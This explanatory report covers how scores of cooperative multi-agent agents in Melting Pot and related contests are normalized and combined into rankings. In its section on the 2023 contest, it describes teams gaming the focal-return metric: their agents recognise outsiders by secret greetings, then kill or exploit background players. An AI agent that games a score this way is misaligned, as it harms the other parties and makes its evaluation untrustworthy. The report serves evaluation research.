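# Aggregating per-scenario scores into rankings of cooperative agents

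## What is ranked, and the steps from test episodes to a ranking

A ranking of cooperative AI agents orders the agents, or the methods that produce them, by how well they do in games where each player's result depends on what the others do. To build one, researchers place every agent among various co-players, run the game many times, and record a score for each situation. They then turn the table of scores into an ordered list. Most of the method comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a field in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own numerical rewards. More recently, researchers have applied the same method to agents built on large language models.

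The games of most interest are mixed-motive, meaning that the players' interests only partly overlap. In *Melting Pot Contest*, a report on a 2023 competition, Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) call the ability being tested cooperative intelligence. They define it informally as an agent's ability to achieve its own goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across a wide range of environments and other agents.

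### Why the co-players are strangers

Clean Up, a video game for seven artificial players, shows why the other agents matter so much. A player earns one point for each apple it eats. The apples grow in an orchard beside a river that fills with pollution at a constant rate. They grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and stop growing past a certain level of pollution. Any player can clean the river, but it has to leave the orchard and go to the river to do so, and it forgoes apples while it works. Everyone benefits from the cleaning, so each player does best in the short run if somebody else does it.

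Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained groups of players on the game Clean Up with several learning algorithms. One of these, OPRE, produced players that averaged 0.0 points per episode (one run of the game) alongside their training partners. The researchers then put three of the same players with four unfamiliar ones that spent their time cleaning the river, and the three averaged 330.6 points. OPRE's score at Clean Up is defined only for a given choice of co-players. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *CoopEval* that in general-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss, testers can measure an agent's performance only relative to a population of other agents.

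The population an agent trained with is a convenient choice of test partners but a poor one. Agents are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) illustrates the problem with two separately trained agents that must pick the same card without communicating. Each has settled on an arbitrary convention during training, and neither knows the other's. Even agents trained with the same algorithm may fail to cooperate if they started from different random seeds, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who never test agents with unfamiliar partners may mistake a closer fit between agents that trained together for progress.

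### The Melting Pot protocol

Melting Pot, DeepMind's public suite of test games, is the main source of the method and most of its vocabulary. A *substrate* is a game's map, objects, and rules of movement and reward, without the players. *Focal players* are the ones under test. *Background players* are co-players that the testers supply and the focal players have not met in training. A *scenario* combines a substrate, a set of background players and a fixed number of places for focal players. The first release (Leibo et al., 2021) had 21 substrates and more than 80 scenarios. Version 2.0 (Agapiou et al., 2022) has over 50 substrates and over 250 scenarios.

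Researchers may train agents on the substrate by any method and for as long as they like, but never with the background players. Most background players are bots trained with reinforcement learning. The designers reward a bot for a chosen behaviour, sometimes chain several learned behaviours with simple code, and then watch 10 to 30 episodes to check that the bot does what they intended. For example, one of the Clean Up bots cleans only while other players are cleaning.

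A *held-out scenario* is one that the testers keep from the agents and their designers until the test. The public suite only partly meets this definition, since anyone can read the descriptions of its scenarios, and the protocol relies on researchers not to train on them. The organizers of the 2023 contest withheld more. They gave entrants 22 public scenarios to practise on and built 51 others for the final ranking. Entrants never saw the code or background players of those 51, but during a ten-day practice phase they received scores on 12 of them and could adjust their agents in response.

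Scenarios also differ in the share of focal players. In *resident mode* the focal players are the majority and must keep cooperating when a few strangers arrive. In *visitor mode* they are the minority and usually have to learn the majority's habits and fit in. Leibo and colleagues motivate the distinction with a maker of self-driving cars, which cannot know in advance whether its cars will be a few among human drivers or most of the traffic. A policy (the rule by which an agent picks its actions) that works well when few players use it can work badly when many do. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of overconsumption, which may do no harm when one member of a large group does it but may ruin the resource when many do.

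The *universalization test* is the extreme case, with no background players. Testers ordinarily make a separate random draw from the trained group for each focal place, but here they draw one policy and put copies of it in every place. Leibo and colleagues use the test to answer the question "what if everyone behaved like that?" In Clean Up, free riders score poorly because a group of seven gets no apples, and so do players that clean too much and hardly eat. One algorithm in the 2021 study, a version of V-MPO, averaged 188.6 points with the group it trained in and 13.5 under universalization. This drop is what one would expect if the group had divided the labour, with some members cleaning while others ate, but the two averages alone don't establish this. Because the test needs no background players, a developer could train on it, and it would then reveal nothing about generalization. Leibo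 and colleagues keep it as a diagnostic aid.

The ranking compares training methods. Leibo and colleagues treat a method as a function that takes a substrate and returns a population of policies, and they judge it by how that population does in the scenarios. In the code repository for Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, the developers also offer the score as a way to rank learning algorithms. However, a method's name covers many engineering choices, which can change between studies. In 2021 the order of the three main algorithms was V-MPO, OPRE, A3C. In 2022 it was A3C (by then under the name ACB), V-MPO, OPRE. Agapiou and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the change was a component that rescales rewards during learning. V-MPO already had it in the 2021 study, and they had since added it to the other two. The cause remains uncertain because they had also changed the computing set-up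 and added scenarios.

In contests, it is even less clear what is being ranked. Officially, the 2023 contest evaluated training methods too, but entrants submitted one finished population for each of four substrates, and the winning team had written its policies by hand for each game. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 Concordia Contest, in which entrants submitted code that wraps around a language model, so that contest's ranking compares agent designs. Readers need to know what a row stands for before they can interpret a ranking.

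### From a score table to a ranking

The *score table* has one row per agent and one column per scenario. The 2023 contest produced a table with 23 teams and 51 scenarios. A smaller table, from Leibo and colleagues' raw results for Clean Up, is enough to show the difficulties. Each entry is the focal players' average reward per episode. "Prosocial" marks a variant whose players shared their rewards during training. R and V stand for resident and visitor mode. A reciprocator is a background player that cleans only while enough others do.

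| Training method | Altruists who clean (V) | Free riders (R) | Turn-takers, cleaning first (V) | Turn-takers, eating first (V) | One reciprocator (R) | Two reciprocators (R) | Universalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C prosocial | 380.3 | 3.5 | 156.8 | 113.6 | 144.9 | 194.4 | 20.9 |
| OPRE | 330.6 | 0.0 | 181.3 | 126.0 | 76.8 | 134.4 | 0.0 |
| OPRE prosocial | 290.7 | 18.7 | 122.5 | 90.1 | 124.9 | 150.6 | 16.7 |
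| V-MPO prosocial | 354.5 | 28.4 | 185.1 | 159.3 | 250.5 | 271.7 | 13.5 |

Prosocial V-MPO has the highest entry in five of the seven columns, and most reasonable procedures would rank it first. But the order of the two OPRE variants depends on five decisions: what to score, how to normalize the scores, which scenarios to include and how to weight them, which rule to use to combine them, and how to check that the ranking is stable.

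The entries count only what focal players earn, so a visitor in the first column scores highest by spending all its time eating apples while the background players clean. A tester who considers this a failure of cooperation needs a different score, such as one that includes what the background players earn.

The ranking also depends on the scale of the columns. A plain average over all seven gives OPRE 121.3 and prosocial OPRE 116.3. But OPRE's lead of about 40 points among the altruists is more than twice prosocial OPRE's entire score among free riders, so the altruist column outweighs the free-rider column. Dividing each column by its highest entry before averaging reverses the order, with 0.49 for OPRE and 0.64 for prosocial OPRE.

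The choice of scenarios can also change the ranking. OPRE scores 212.6 raw points to its prosocial variant's 167.8 over the three visitor scenarios, but 70.4 to 98.1 over the three resident ones. In a whole suite, this choice can decide which algorithm ranks first. Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, and Leibo and colleagues reported in 2021 that their three main algorithms did about equally well in mixed-motive games, while V-MPO did better than the others in competitive ones such as King of the Hill. V-MPO's first place in the overall ranking is therefore weak evidence about cooperation.

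Scenario scores can also be combined by voting instead of averaging. If each scenario counts as one vote for the OPRE variant that scored higher in it, the prosocial variant wins four to three, even though its average over the same raw scores is lower.

The last decision is how to account for chance. In the 2021 study, each algorithm had a single training run per substrate, so a five-point gap between two averages may only reflect a lucky run. More test episodes would not rule this out, because they would only measure the same trained players more precisely. That requires more training runs, such as the three per method and substrate that Agapiou and colleagues used in 2022.

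### Three uses of a ranking

The right choice among these depends on what the ranking is for. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, distinguishes evaluations for development, system selection, deployment and research, and notes that their design priorities often conflict. For cooperative agents, three uses cover most cases.

One purpose of a ranking is to pick the winner of a contest. This requires a complete order, produced by a rule that the organizers announce in advance and that entrants cannot easily game, since entrants will tune their agents to whatever the rule rewards. Trivedi and colleagues found that several of the strongest teams in 2023 had optimized heavily for the single published measure, even at the expense of cooperation with the background players. A contest rule need not capture everything about cooperation, but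 some entrants will look for whatever it leaves out.

To track research progress, researchers need scenarios and reference scores that stay fixed from year to year, so that the numbers remain comparable. They also need the separate columns more than the final order, because the columns show where a method fails. But with repeated use, developers may come to fit their systems to a fixed test, as *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, a 2025 survey, notes for benchmarks in general. The contest announced on the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* page combines this use with the first. It offers $10,000 in prizes and is also meant to drive progress and build consensus on how to measure cooperation, using a single list ordered by average return for both.

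A ranking is less useful to someone judging whether an agent is fit for deployment, who needs to know whether it is good enough alongside the others it will actually meet. Prosocial V-MPO tops most of the table above, yet it earns a tenth as much among three free riders as it does alongside one reciprocator, and a carmaker whose product might fill the roads would look closely at its score of 13.5 under universalization. Such a buyer would weight scenarios by how likely and how harmful they are, set minimum scores for the worst of them, and check how the agent affects everyone else. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the background players' returns, and how equally those returns are spread, as a hint of how the agents might affect people. A ranking can also put an agent first when none is usable. In the Collaborative Cooking games of the 2021 suite, no algorithm did better than random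 play, even with the partners it had trained with.

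## Choosing the score: the average return of the focal players

An episode of a multi-agent game produces a separate total reward for each player, but a score table holds only one number per agent and scenario. Melting Pot uses the *focal per-capita return*, which is the total reward per player in an episode, averaged over the focal players only.

### The formula

Suppose a game has N players, of whom m are focal. Let cᵢ be 1 if player i is focal and 0 if it is a background player, and let Rᵢ be player i's return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Then

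focal per-capita return = (1/m) × Σᵢ cᵢ E[Rᵢ]

where the sum runs over all N players. E stands for the expected value, which allows for the random draw of policies to fill the places and for chance events during play. Testers estimate it by averaging over many episodes.

In a hypothetical game with five focal and three background players, the focal players earn 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 points in one episode, and the background players earn 9, 8 and 7. The focal returns add up to 45, so the score is 45/5 = 9.0. The score excludes the background players' 24 points.

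Suppose a second team's agents play the same scenario but drive the background players off the best land, and one or two of the agents then take most of it. The focal players earn 22, 14, 8, 4 and 2, and the background players earn 3, 0 and 0. The score is 50/5 = 10.0, so the second team ranks above the first. But the eight players together earn 53 points, compared with 69 in the first team's run. The background players earn seven eighths less, and three of the five focal players earn less than their counterparts on the first team. The formula has no term for harm to outsiders or for inequality among the focal players.

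Leibo and colleagues chose this score because they wanted a measure that is easy to interpret, shows which problems remain unsolved and lets researchers compare algorithms. The score also has to work in every game of a varied suite. Agapiou and colleagues note that the obvious alternative, the total return of all players, fails in zero-sum games because it is always zero. In Melting Pot's version of rock, paper, scissors, the winner of an encounter gains 10 points and the loser loses 10, so the total is the same however well the focal players do. This is a good reason to avoid the total in a suite that includes competitive games, but a weaker one in a contest made up only of mixed-motive games, such as the one in 2023.

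### When a high score takes cooperation

The contest's organizers expected a high focal return to indicate cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Cooperative AI Contest* (2023), described games in which players would need to cooperate to attain a high per-capita return. Trivedi and colleagues restricted the contest to scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare, which they defined as the sum of all players' returns. This restriction ensures that an agent can do well by cooperating, but it does not rule out earning a higher return at another player's expense.

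Whether such a way exists depends largely on how the background players behave. In Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena, eight players walk around collecting tokens that stand for "cooperate" or "defect", and then meet in pairs. If both players have committed fully to cooperating, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. A lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. One scenario places a single focal player among seven bots that cooperate until somebody defects against them and then defect for the rest of the episode. The focal player does well there only by cooperating. Similarly, some of the reciprocators in Clean Up start cleaning only when three others are cleaning, so the focal players must do some of the work to get any help.

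Other background players cooperate unconditionally, and focal players can score more by exploiting them. Agapiou and colleagues say that a focal player visiting a group of unconditional cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma game would earn the most by always defecting, although it cannot know at the start what kind of players it has met. In one scenario of Territory: Rooms, where players earn points by holding painted walls, the only background player does nothing. The eight focal players can remove it from the game and divide its land.

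Resident mode gives focal players a reason to cooperate, since they mostly meet each other. But it can also reward them for treating outsiders worse. Suppose seven focal players play the Prisoner's Dilemma game with one unconditional cooperator, and each player is equally likely to meet any of the other seven. If the focal players always cooperate, they average 3 points per encounter. If they always defect, they average (6 × 1 + 5)/7, or about 1.6. If they cooperate with each other and defect against the outsider, they average (6 × 3 + 5)/7, or about 3.3, and the outsider gets nothing. The last strategy has the highest focal return, but it requires the focal players to recognize the outsider.

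Living off others does not always lower the group's total return. Agapiou and colleagues argue that visitors who spend their time eating apples in Clean Up are doing what is best for the group, since the altruists seldom eat the apples themselves. In their version of Chicken, two players who both yield earn 3 points each, for a total of 6. An aggressive player who meets a yielding one earns 5 and leaves it 2, for a total of 7. Whether this counts as a failure of cooperation depends on whether the tester cares about the total or about how the yielding player fares.

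### The 2023 Melting Pot Contest

In the 2023 contest, many teams tried to maximize focal return on four substrates. Two were the Prisoner's Dilemma game and Clean Up. The third was Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. Berries ripen faster the more common their colour is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the players prefer red berries and half prefer green. The fourth was Territory: Rooms, in which nine players start in separate rooms and earn points from the walls they have painted. A player can destroy walls with a beam and invade its neighbours. A player hit twice by the beam is out for the rest of the episode, and others can claim its walls.

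More than 600 people took part, in over 100 teams. The contest had three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice generalization | 12 of the 51 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final evaluation | All 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

In the last phase, teams could only choose from their earlier submissions. Each picked up to three, and the best of these determined its rank. The organizers normalized the scores against baseline agents, so that a score above 1.0 beat the best baseline, and then averaged them. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a reanalysis of the contest data, reports that eight weaker submissions had only 20 episodes per scenario instead of 80. This has little effect on the top places.

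The winning team refined its hand-written rules by watching how they performed in each game. Its agents for Clean Up first line up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others in the line harvest apples for the rest of the episode. A cleaner leaves to eat once it has seen no dirt for 20 steps or has seen enough other players in the water, and it returns when the apples run out. This is a sensible division of labour, and it also takes advantage of any background player that cleans.

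In Territory: Rooms the winning agents open with a fixed routine of turning and firing the paint beam, and they treat any neighbour that does not perform it as a background player. An agent can see only about half of the other players at the start, so two agents that meet later fire the paint beam at each other as a greeting. To catch impostors, the agents also treat anyone who fires the beam more than eight times as an outsider, since there are only eight other players to greet. Once they have identified the background players, the agents take over those players' walls, stay out of range of their weapons and try to shoot them when they are within reach.

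Other leading teams had the same idea. One had its agents paint only the middle of each wall at the start, to show that they belonged to the same group. In Allelopathic Harvest, the team tried to have them turn blue, an unpopular colour, but it mixed up the codes for red and blue and did poorly in that game. Another team wrote that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma game was to cooperate with focal players and defect against the background population. It could not find a way to tell the two groups apart using only the images, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

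After the contest, Trivedi and colleagues compared the focal and background returns of the top 12 submissions and watched videos of them playing. Submissions with a high focal return often left the background players with a low one, and the problem was worse for hand-written policies than for learned ones. In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal agents kill the only background player and then share the territory. In Clean Up, some focal agents recognized each other by forming a line, began cleaning so that a reciprocating background player would join in, and then left it to clean while they ate. The organizers do not consider the behavior in Clean Up necessarily antisocial.

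The organizers had assumed that learning agents would not exploit the difference between focal and background players, and they had not accounted for hand-written agents. Tešić and colleagues add that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that required no prosocial ability.

The comparison rests on average returns and selected videos, so it is uncertain how much harm the teams did. A low background return does not by itself prove mistreatment, because walls in Territory are limited and one player's gain is often another's loss even when nobody attacks. Measuring the harm would require knowing what the same background players earn when baseline agents fill the focal places. But the recognition routines are direct evidence of intent, since the teams describe them in their own accounts. These teams built agents that treat strangers differently because the ranking counted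 only the returns of their own side.

### Measuring what happens to everyone else

The simplest remedy is to compute the *background per-capita return*, which is the total reward in an episode averaged over the background players rather than the focal players. In the invented game, it is 8.0 for the first team and 1.0 for the second, which reverses their order.

To measure how evenly players share the rewards, Leibo and colleagues adapt an index from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The *equality index* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard measure of income inequality. For n players with returns r₁ to rₙ,

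equality = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ|) / (2n Σᵢ rᵢ)

The double sum adds up the differences between all pairs of players, counting each pair twice. Leibo and colleagues replace negative returns with zero before applying the formula. If all players earn the same positive amount, the index is 1. For the second team's background players, who earned 3, 0 and 0, the double sum is 12 and the divisor is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18, so the index is 1 − 12/18, or about 0.33. Leibo and colleagues describe the index as 0 when one player receives everything, but their formula gives 1/n in that case, as in this example. Values from groups of different sizes are therefore not quite comparable.

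| Measure | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Focal per-capita return | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| Background per-capita return | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Total return of all eight players | 69 | 53 |
| Equality among focal players | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Equality among background players | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| Equality among all eight players | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Lowest return of any player | 7 | 0 |

Each of these measures misses something. The equality index depends only on the players' shares of the total, so a group whose members each earn one point gets a perfect 1. If there is only one background player, equality among background players is 1 whenever that player earns anything, so the index could not have shown how a lone outsider was treated in Territory: Rooms unless testers computed it over all the players.

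The background return can also fail to reveal such a case, depending on which scenarios testers measure it in. Leibo and colleagues left out resident-mode scenarios when they reported background returns, because those scenarios have few background players and the averages would come from small samples. But a scenario with a lone outsider among many focal players is a resident-mode scenario. To catch the behaviour seen in the contest, testers have to include these scenarios and run more episodes to make up for the small samples.

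A low background return is also not always a fault. In one Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, six focal players meet two bots that always defect. Agapiou and colleagues recommend that the focal players cooperate at first and then defect against whoever defected against them. A defector then gets 1 point per encounter instead of 5. An agent that let the bots exploit it would have a higher background return, but few people would call it the better cooperator.

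Trivedi and colleagues used the plain sum of returns for simplicity, but concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have guarded better against antisocial behaviour. They mention two alternatives. Rawlsian welfare is the return of the worst-off player. Nash welfare is the product of all the returns, so it falls to zero if any player ends with nothing. Either would separate the two invented teams sharply. In Chicken, however, aggression lowers Rawlsian welfare, because the yielding player's return falls from 3 to 2, but raises Nash welfare, because the product of the two returns rises from 9 to 10. It also raises the sum.

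Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can adequately track a group with mixed incentives, and one of their experiments supports this. They trained twelve agents to harvest apples that grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. Agents could also tag each other with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps. Besides total return and equality, the researchers tracked sustainability (how late in the episode, on average, agents collect their rewards) and peace (how much of the time agents spend untagged). The agents first learned to harvest so fast that they wiped out the apples. Later the total return recovered and slightly passed its original level, while peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to tag each other, which left fewer of them harvesting at any moment and gave the apples time to grow back. The total return alone does not distinguish this from a group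 that had learned restraint.

### Testing only where mutual gain pays

Testers can also keep the score simple and change the scenarios. For the 2024 Concordia Contest, the successor to the Melting Pot Contest, Smith and colleagues define a scenario as *cooperation-eliciting* if a focal agent does well if and only if it takes the opportunities for mutual gain. This is stricter than the 2023 condition, which required only that an agent could do well while promoting welfare. The designers divide the strategies in a game into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, then choose background players so that only cooperative strategies do well. In principle, they can then score an agent by the proportion of players who end up cooperating, without comparing one player's welfare with another's.

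The contest did not always follow this definition. Smith and colleagues included some background players that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt. They also acknowledge that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour.

The approach also has a drawback when it works perfectly. If exploitation never raises an agent's score, an agent that would exploit a stranger given the chance can behave exactly like one that would not. A contest organizer may accept this, since entrants then have nothing to gain from writing recognition routines. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent also needs a test in which exploitation does raise the score and the tester records what happens to the background players.

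### The case for one primary score

The choice of score can reverse a comparison between training methods. In 2021, Leibo and colleagues trained each of their three algorithms both in its ordinary form and in a prosocial variant with shared rewards. Background players earned more on average alongside the prosocial agents, except in the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games, where those agents had not learned the task well enough to be useful partners. Equality among the background players usually did not fall, although in Chicken their average return rose substantially while inequality increased slightly.

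Yet the prosocial agents had lower focal returns overall. Some had learned only to cooperate, which worked in training but let defectors exploit them in the tests. Sharing rewards also makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. Clean Up was an exception, because only prosocial agents learned to play it significantly better than at random. Ranking by focal return would therefore usually favour the ordinary versions, and ranking by background return the prosocial ones. Neither ranking shows which agents cooperate better, because an agent that others can easily exploit is not achieving its own goals. The evidence is also limited, since it comes from single training runs and the background returns were measured only in scenarios where focal players did not outnumber the others.

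Leibo and colleagues still defend a single primary score, because readers could not compare results if each research group chose its own mixture of welfare measures. Side effects can go in separate columns, which are easy to compute because the same test episodes already contain every player's rewards. This is a good answer for tracking research progress, as long as researchers publish the extra columns.

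That answer is weaker for a contest, where teams have little reason to improve a number that does not affect their rank. An organizer could keep focal return as the primary score but accept a submission only if background players earn at least as much with it as with the baseline agents. This condition should apply only in scenarios where the background players are willing to cooperate. Otherwise it would penalize agents for defending themselves against bots that defect or invade.

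## Normalizing scores against baseline agents

The Clean Up table showed that scenarios with large numbers dominate an average of raw returns. The problem is worse across games, where players earn points for different things. In King of the Hill, every member of a team earns a point for each time step the team controls the middle of the map. In Pure Coordination, players earn at most a point each when two of them meet after collecting tokens of the same colour. In the 2021 results of Leibo and colleagues, V-MPO beat A3C by 1,522.8 points in one King of the Hill scenario, while A3C beat V-MPO by 0.9 points in one Pure Coordination scenario. That 0.9 lead is substantial, because a random agent scored 0.2 and an agent trained on the scenario itself scored 3.7, but it would barely affect an average of raw returns. The unit is also arbitrary. If the designers of Clean Up had awarded ten points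 per apple instead of one, the players' task would be the same, but the game would count ten times as much in the average.

*Min-max normalization* puts the scenarios on a common scale. For each scenario, the tester picks two reference scores, a lower anchor L and an upper anchor U, and converts every raw score x:

normalized score = (x − L) / (U − L)

An agent that scores L, the lower anchor, gets 0, and an agent that scores U, the upper anchor, gets 1. The difference U − L is the *range*. Scores below L become negative, and scores above U become greater than 1.

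Normalized scores can depend heavily on the anchors, as they do in Commons Harvest: Closed. Sixteen players gather apples, some of which are in rooms that a single player can defend. In scenario 0, two unfamiliar bots that tend to shoot other players join fourteen focal players. V-MPO scored 96.8, A3C 48.3, and a random agent 0.2. An *exploiter*, an agent trained directly on this scenario, scored only 36.1.

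| Anchors | Lower | Upper | Range | A3C | V-MPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent and exploiter | 0.2 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 1.34 | 2.69 | 1.35 |
| Worst and best agent tested | 0.2 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Worst and best earlier baseline, if V-MPO were a newcomer | 0.2 | 48.3 | 48.1 | 1.00 | 2.01 | 1.01 |

V-MPO leads by 48.5 raw points in every row, but its normalized lead is 2.7 times as large when the upper anchor is the exploiter as when it is the best tested agent.

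### Choosing the anchors

The random agent picks each action with equal probability and ignores its observations. The exploiter trains directly in the test scenario, with its own return as its reward, for as long as the tested agents train on the substrate. These baselines are meant to show how an agent would score with no skill and with advance knowledge of the test. They don't depend on the other agents in the table, so adding new agents doesn't change what a score means. Researchers still use similar baselines. *Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models* (2026), for example, scales its results on three tasks between a random and an expert reference and reports both values for each task.

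A tester can instead use the worst and best agents in the table, including the random agent and the exploiter. Leibo and colleagues normalized their published scores this way, as did Agapiou and colleagues in 2022. Every score then lies between 0 and 1, and the range is positive unless all agents tie. But a new agent that sets a record in one scenario lowers the other agents' scores there, and a score of 1 means only that no other agent did better.

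Contest organizers can set the anchors to the worst and best scores of baselines that predate the entries. Scores above 1 then indicate progress. AIcrowd, which hosted the 2023 Melting Pot Contest, described this rule on the contest page.

Normalizing scores against theoretical limits requires no reference agents. *ConventionPlay* (2026), a study of agents that work with unfamiliar partners, scales returns to each environment's known range. But many of its test partners have limited abilities, so even a perfect agent could not reach 100% with them. The study therefore calculates the best achievable return with each partner and plots the average as a reference line. Theoretical limits are also hard to find in games such as Clean Up, where the highest possible return depends on how the background players behave.

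The return of the best possible partner can itself serve as the upper anchor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, introduced a measure of this kind for fully cooperative games, in which all players want the same outcome. They train each test partner to favour certain behaviours, and alongside it they train an approximate *best response*, meaning the agent that earns the most with that partner. Their measure, *best-response proximity*, is a ratio:

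best-response proximity = (tested agent's return with the partner) / (best response's return with the partner)

This is min-max normalization with a lower anchor of zero. In a football game, agents trained only by self-play scored 0.20, about a fifth of what a well-matched teammate would have earned. The best of the other methods scored 0.81.

Wang and colleagues prefer the ratio to the average return because it shows how far an agent falls short of what was possible and accounts for differences in partners' ability. With this measure, they found that current methods did worse with expert partners than with moderate ones. Raw returns could hide this weakness, because teams with an expert tend to get higher returns anyway.

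The method is only as accurate as its approximation of each partner's best response. *ROTATE* (2025), which also scales returns to each partner's best response, includes a check on this approximation. For each of two games, the researchers took five partners that their method had generated for training and trained a second set of best responses with twice the budget. In a simple foraging game, the two versions differed by at most 0.010 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5. In Counter Circuit, a cooking game, the average difference was only 0.9 points, but the largest differences were 23.4 and 29.1 points in opposite directions, so errors that cancel on average can still distort scores in individual scenarios. For one partner, the original best response earned 178.4 points and the one trained with twice the budget earned 149.3. An agent that earned 100 points with this partner would score 0.56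 against the first and 0.67 against the second.

In a mixed-motive game, the best response to a player that always cooperates may be to exploit it, so the agent that exploits it most successfully would score 1. Melting Pot's exploiters are approximate best responses of this kind.

### The range is a hidden weight

Suppose that a tester combines n scenarios in a weighted average. Let wⱼ be the explicit weight of scenario j, which is 1/n in a plain average. Let Lⱼ be its lower anchor and Rⱼ its range, and let aⱼ and bⱼ be the raw scores of two agents, A and B. Their overall scores are

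A's score = Σⱼ wⱼ (aⱼ − Lⱼ) / Rⱼ

B's score = Σⱼ wⱼ (bⱼ − Lⱼ) / Rⱼ

Subtracting the second from the first gives

A's score − B's score = Σⱼ (wⱼ / Rⱼ) (aⱼ − bⱼ)

The lower anchor affects the comparison between two agents only through the range Rⱼ, because the formula subtracts it from both agents' scores and it cancels. Each raw point of difference between the agents counts wⱼ/Rⱼ, so with equal wⱼ, a scenario with half the range has twice the weight per point. A tester who sets all the wⱼ equal may therefore believe that the scores are unweighted when they are not.

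In *Counterfactual Semantic-Social World Models*, which uses three tasks, the scores of the random and expert reference agents are 50.68 points apart in Spread and 11.51 points apart in Adversary. One raw point in Adversary therefore counts 4.4 times as much as one in Spread in the study's overall average. This weighting may be reasonable, since a point may be harder to gain in Adversary, but it depends entirely on the two reference agents.

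If a tester doubles every range, all gaps between agents halve and the order stays the same. The order can change only if the ratios between ranges change, and an agent that does better in every scenario still stays ahead as long as all the ranges are positive. When each of two agents does better in some scenarios, the choice of anchors can decide which ranks higher.

This happens in the 2021 data if one averages the Commons Harvest scenario above with a scenario from Collaborative Cooking: Impassable, where one focal player joins three unfamiliar cooks. In the cooking scenario, A3C scored 211.7, V-MPO 125.0, the random agent 198.6 and the exploiter 268.9.

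| Anchors | Agent | Commons Harvest | Cooking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst and best agent tested | A3C | 0.50 | 0.60 | **0.55** |
| Worst and best agent tested | V-MPO | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Random agent and exploiter | A3C | 1.34 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Random agent and exploiter | V-MPO | 2.69 | −1.05 | **0.82** |

With the worst and best tested agents as anchors, the range is 96.6 for Commons Harvest and 143.9 for cooking. With the random agent and the exploiter as anchors, the ranges are 35.9 and 70.3. The Commons Harvest range shrinks by a factor of 2.7 and the cooking range by only 2.0, so Commons Harvest gains weight relative to cooking and V-MPO moves ahead. This example exaggerates the effect because it has only two scenarios, with opposite winners. In a suite of 80 scenarios, changing a few ranges would usually reorder only agents whose averages were already close.

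The derivation holds for means. Wang and colleagues instead combine their ratios with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so the anchors also affect which results it drops. Voting and other rules that use only the order of the agents within each scenario need no normalization.

### How the anchors failed in Melting Pot 2.0

Agapiou and colleagues listed 16 scenarios in which the exploiter did no better than the random agent. Five were in a two-player game of rock, paper, scissors, where they replaced the exploiter with one trained by OPRE, which did well. Of the other eleven, four were cooking scenarios, three were in King of the Hill, and there was one each in Clean Up, Commons Harvest: Closed, Predator-Prey and Territory: Inside Out.

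Leibo and colleagues had seen the same problem in 2021 and suggested two causes. In competitive games, the background players can be too strong for an untrained exploiter to learn anything from losing to them. Self-play is easier at first because an agent's opponents also start untrained and improve with it. In games that require cooperation, exploiters fail because each maximizes only its own return. When one reciprocator joined the focal players in Clean Up, the exploiter earned 160.3 points, while prosocial V-MPO, which had not encountered the scenario before, earned 250.5. Leibo and colleagues suggest that exploiters that share their rewards might make a better upper anchor in such games.

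The formula can fail when the exploiter scores no higher than the random agent. In the Commons Harvest: Closed scenario where four focal players visit twelve hostile bots, both scored 0.0 in 2021, while V-MPO scored 81.2. The range is zero, so the normalized score is undefined. In one King of the Hill scenario, the exploiter scored −991.1 and the random agent −990.6, for a range of −0.5. Dividing by a negative range reverses the order of the agents. V-MPO, which won this scenario with 627.8 points, would get a normalized score of about −3,200, while A3C, with −895.0 points, would get about −190. In an average over 80 scenarios, this one result would lower V-MPO's score by about 40 on a scale that is supposed to run from 0 to 1.

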